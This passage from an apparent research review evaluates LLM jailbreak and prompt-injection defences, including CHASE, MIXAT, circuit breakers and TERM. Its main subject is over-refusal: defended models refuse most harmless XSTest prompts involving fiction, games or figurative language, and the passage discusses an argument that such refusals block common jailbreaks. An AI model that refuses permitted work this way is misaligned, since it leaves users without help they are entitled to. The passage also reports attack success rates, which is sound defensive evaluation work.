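If a defence has learned to refuse a style, it may stop held-out attacks that use that style without recognising what makes them harmful. CHASE, whose gains were largest against attacks built on personas and fictional settings, is a useful case. Markasserithodi and colleagues report that the defended model refused none of 100 harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset. Those prompts were new, but the harmless training examples came from Alpaca too. On XSTest the model answered only 44.4%:

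| Type of XSTest prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Words with a second, harmless meaning | 44% |
| Nonsensical discrimination, real group | 44% |
| Real discrimination, nonsensical group | 40% |
| Safe targets | 28% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Safe contexts, such as games | 8% |

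Even with only 25 prompts per type, the 95% Wilson intervals for the two most extreme types are far apart, at 80% to 99% for public figures and 2% to 25% for safe contexts. The difference between the results for real and fictional people suggests that the model treats fiction itself as a sign of harm.

Fiction is only part of the explanation, and the model may also be reacting to violent words. Markasserithodi and colleagues group figurative language and safe targets with fiction and role play, but a figure of speech doesn't require a fictional setting.

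One argument for refusing harmless requests that involve pretending is that most jailbreaks in circulation use pretence too, so the refusals block a common route. That could be sensible for some products, but it would be a poor choice for a writing assistant. The refusals also weaken the claim that the jailbreak defence has learned to recognise harmful intent behind unfamiliar attacks.

A direct check for over-refusal is to put harmless requests into the same wrappers as the attacks. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a detector of harmful requests flagged 78% of harmless prompts inside a jailbreak wrapper. After the researchers added difficult harmless examples, it flagged none. For the same check, *Command-V* (2025) uses the 221 harmless prompts in WildJailbreak that imitate the style of jailbreaks. Without such a test, CHASE's results can't show how much of its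 gain comes from refusing anything written in the style of a jailbreak.

Models trained to resist prompt injection learn similar shortcuts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that fine-tuned models often refused a harmless task just because it came at the end of the prompt. Inserting trigger words also sharply raised refusals, while inserting matched control words did not, so the trigger words themselves caused the increase.

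### Comparing defences at the same refusal rate

Developers can usually lower a model's attack success rate by making it refuse more often. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening an intervention on a model's activations raised refusal rates on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the gap between the two rates was widest at intermediate strengths. Two defences with different refusal rates may therefore differ only in how strongly their developers applied them, so a fair comparison would be made at the same refusal rate.

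Zou and colleagues compared circuit breakers with activation probes and found that circuit breakers performed better. They matched the defences' refusal rates on WildChat, where all three refused 6.2% of requests on Llama 3, but not on borderline prompts.

*MIXAT* happens to include two Llama 3 8B models that answer almost the same share of XSTest. The model with continuous training answers 48.4%, and the model with mixed training plus GCG answers 47.6%. At least one attack succeeds on 82.5% of behaviours against the first model and 15% against the second, so mixed training's advantage over continuous training doesn't come from refusing more of XSTest.

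*TERM* (2026) plots its own defence and seven others by attack resistance and over-refusal. Its defence leads on both measures for all three main models, so it would probably still rank first if the defences were compared at the same refusal rate, but the order of the others could change.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that a ranking could depend on which harmless prompts the tester uses to match refusal rates. On Qwen2.5 7B, preference training and circuit breakers refuse almost the same share of XSTest (21.6% and 20.6%), but ActorAttack succeeds 38.0% of the time against preference training and 15.5% against circuit breakers. On OR-Bench, however, preference training refuses only 11.7% of prompts, compared with 34.0% for circuit breakers. If preference training were adjusted to refuse 34% as well, the signal detection formula predicts that ActorAttack's success rate against it would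 drop to about 14%, which would erase circuit breakers' lead. This prediction comes from a simple model, and only an experiment could confirm it.

*MIXAT* describes a practical way to compare defences at the same refusal rate. Its training stores the changes to the model in a small add-on, which a tester can scale up or down without retraining. As the researchers increased the scale, attacks succeeded less often and the model eventually began to over-refuse. A tester could adjust each defence this way until all of them refused the same share of a set of harmless prompts that none had trained on.

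Each method would also need several training runs. Three mixed models that differed only in their random seed all had an at-least-one rate of 12.5%, but they answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of XSTest.
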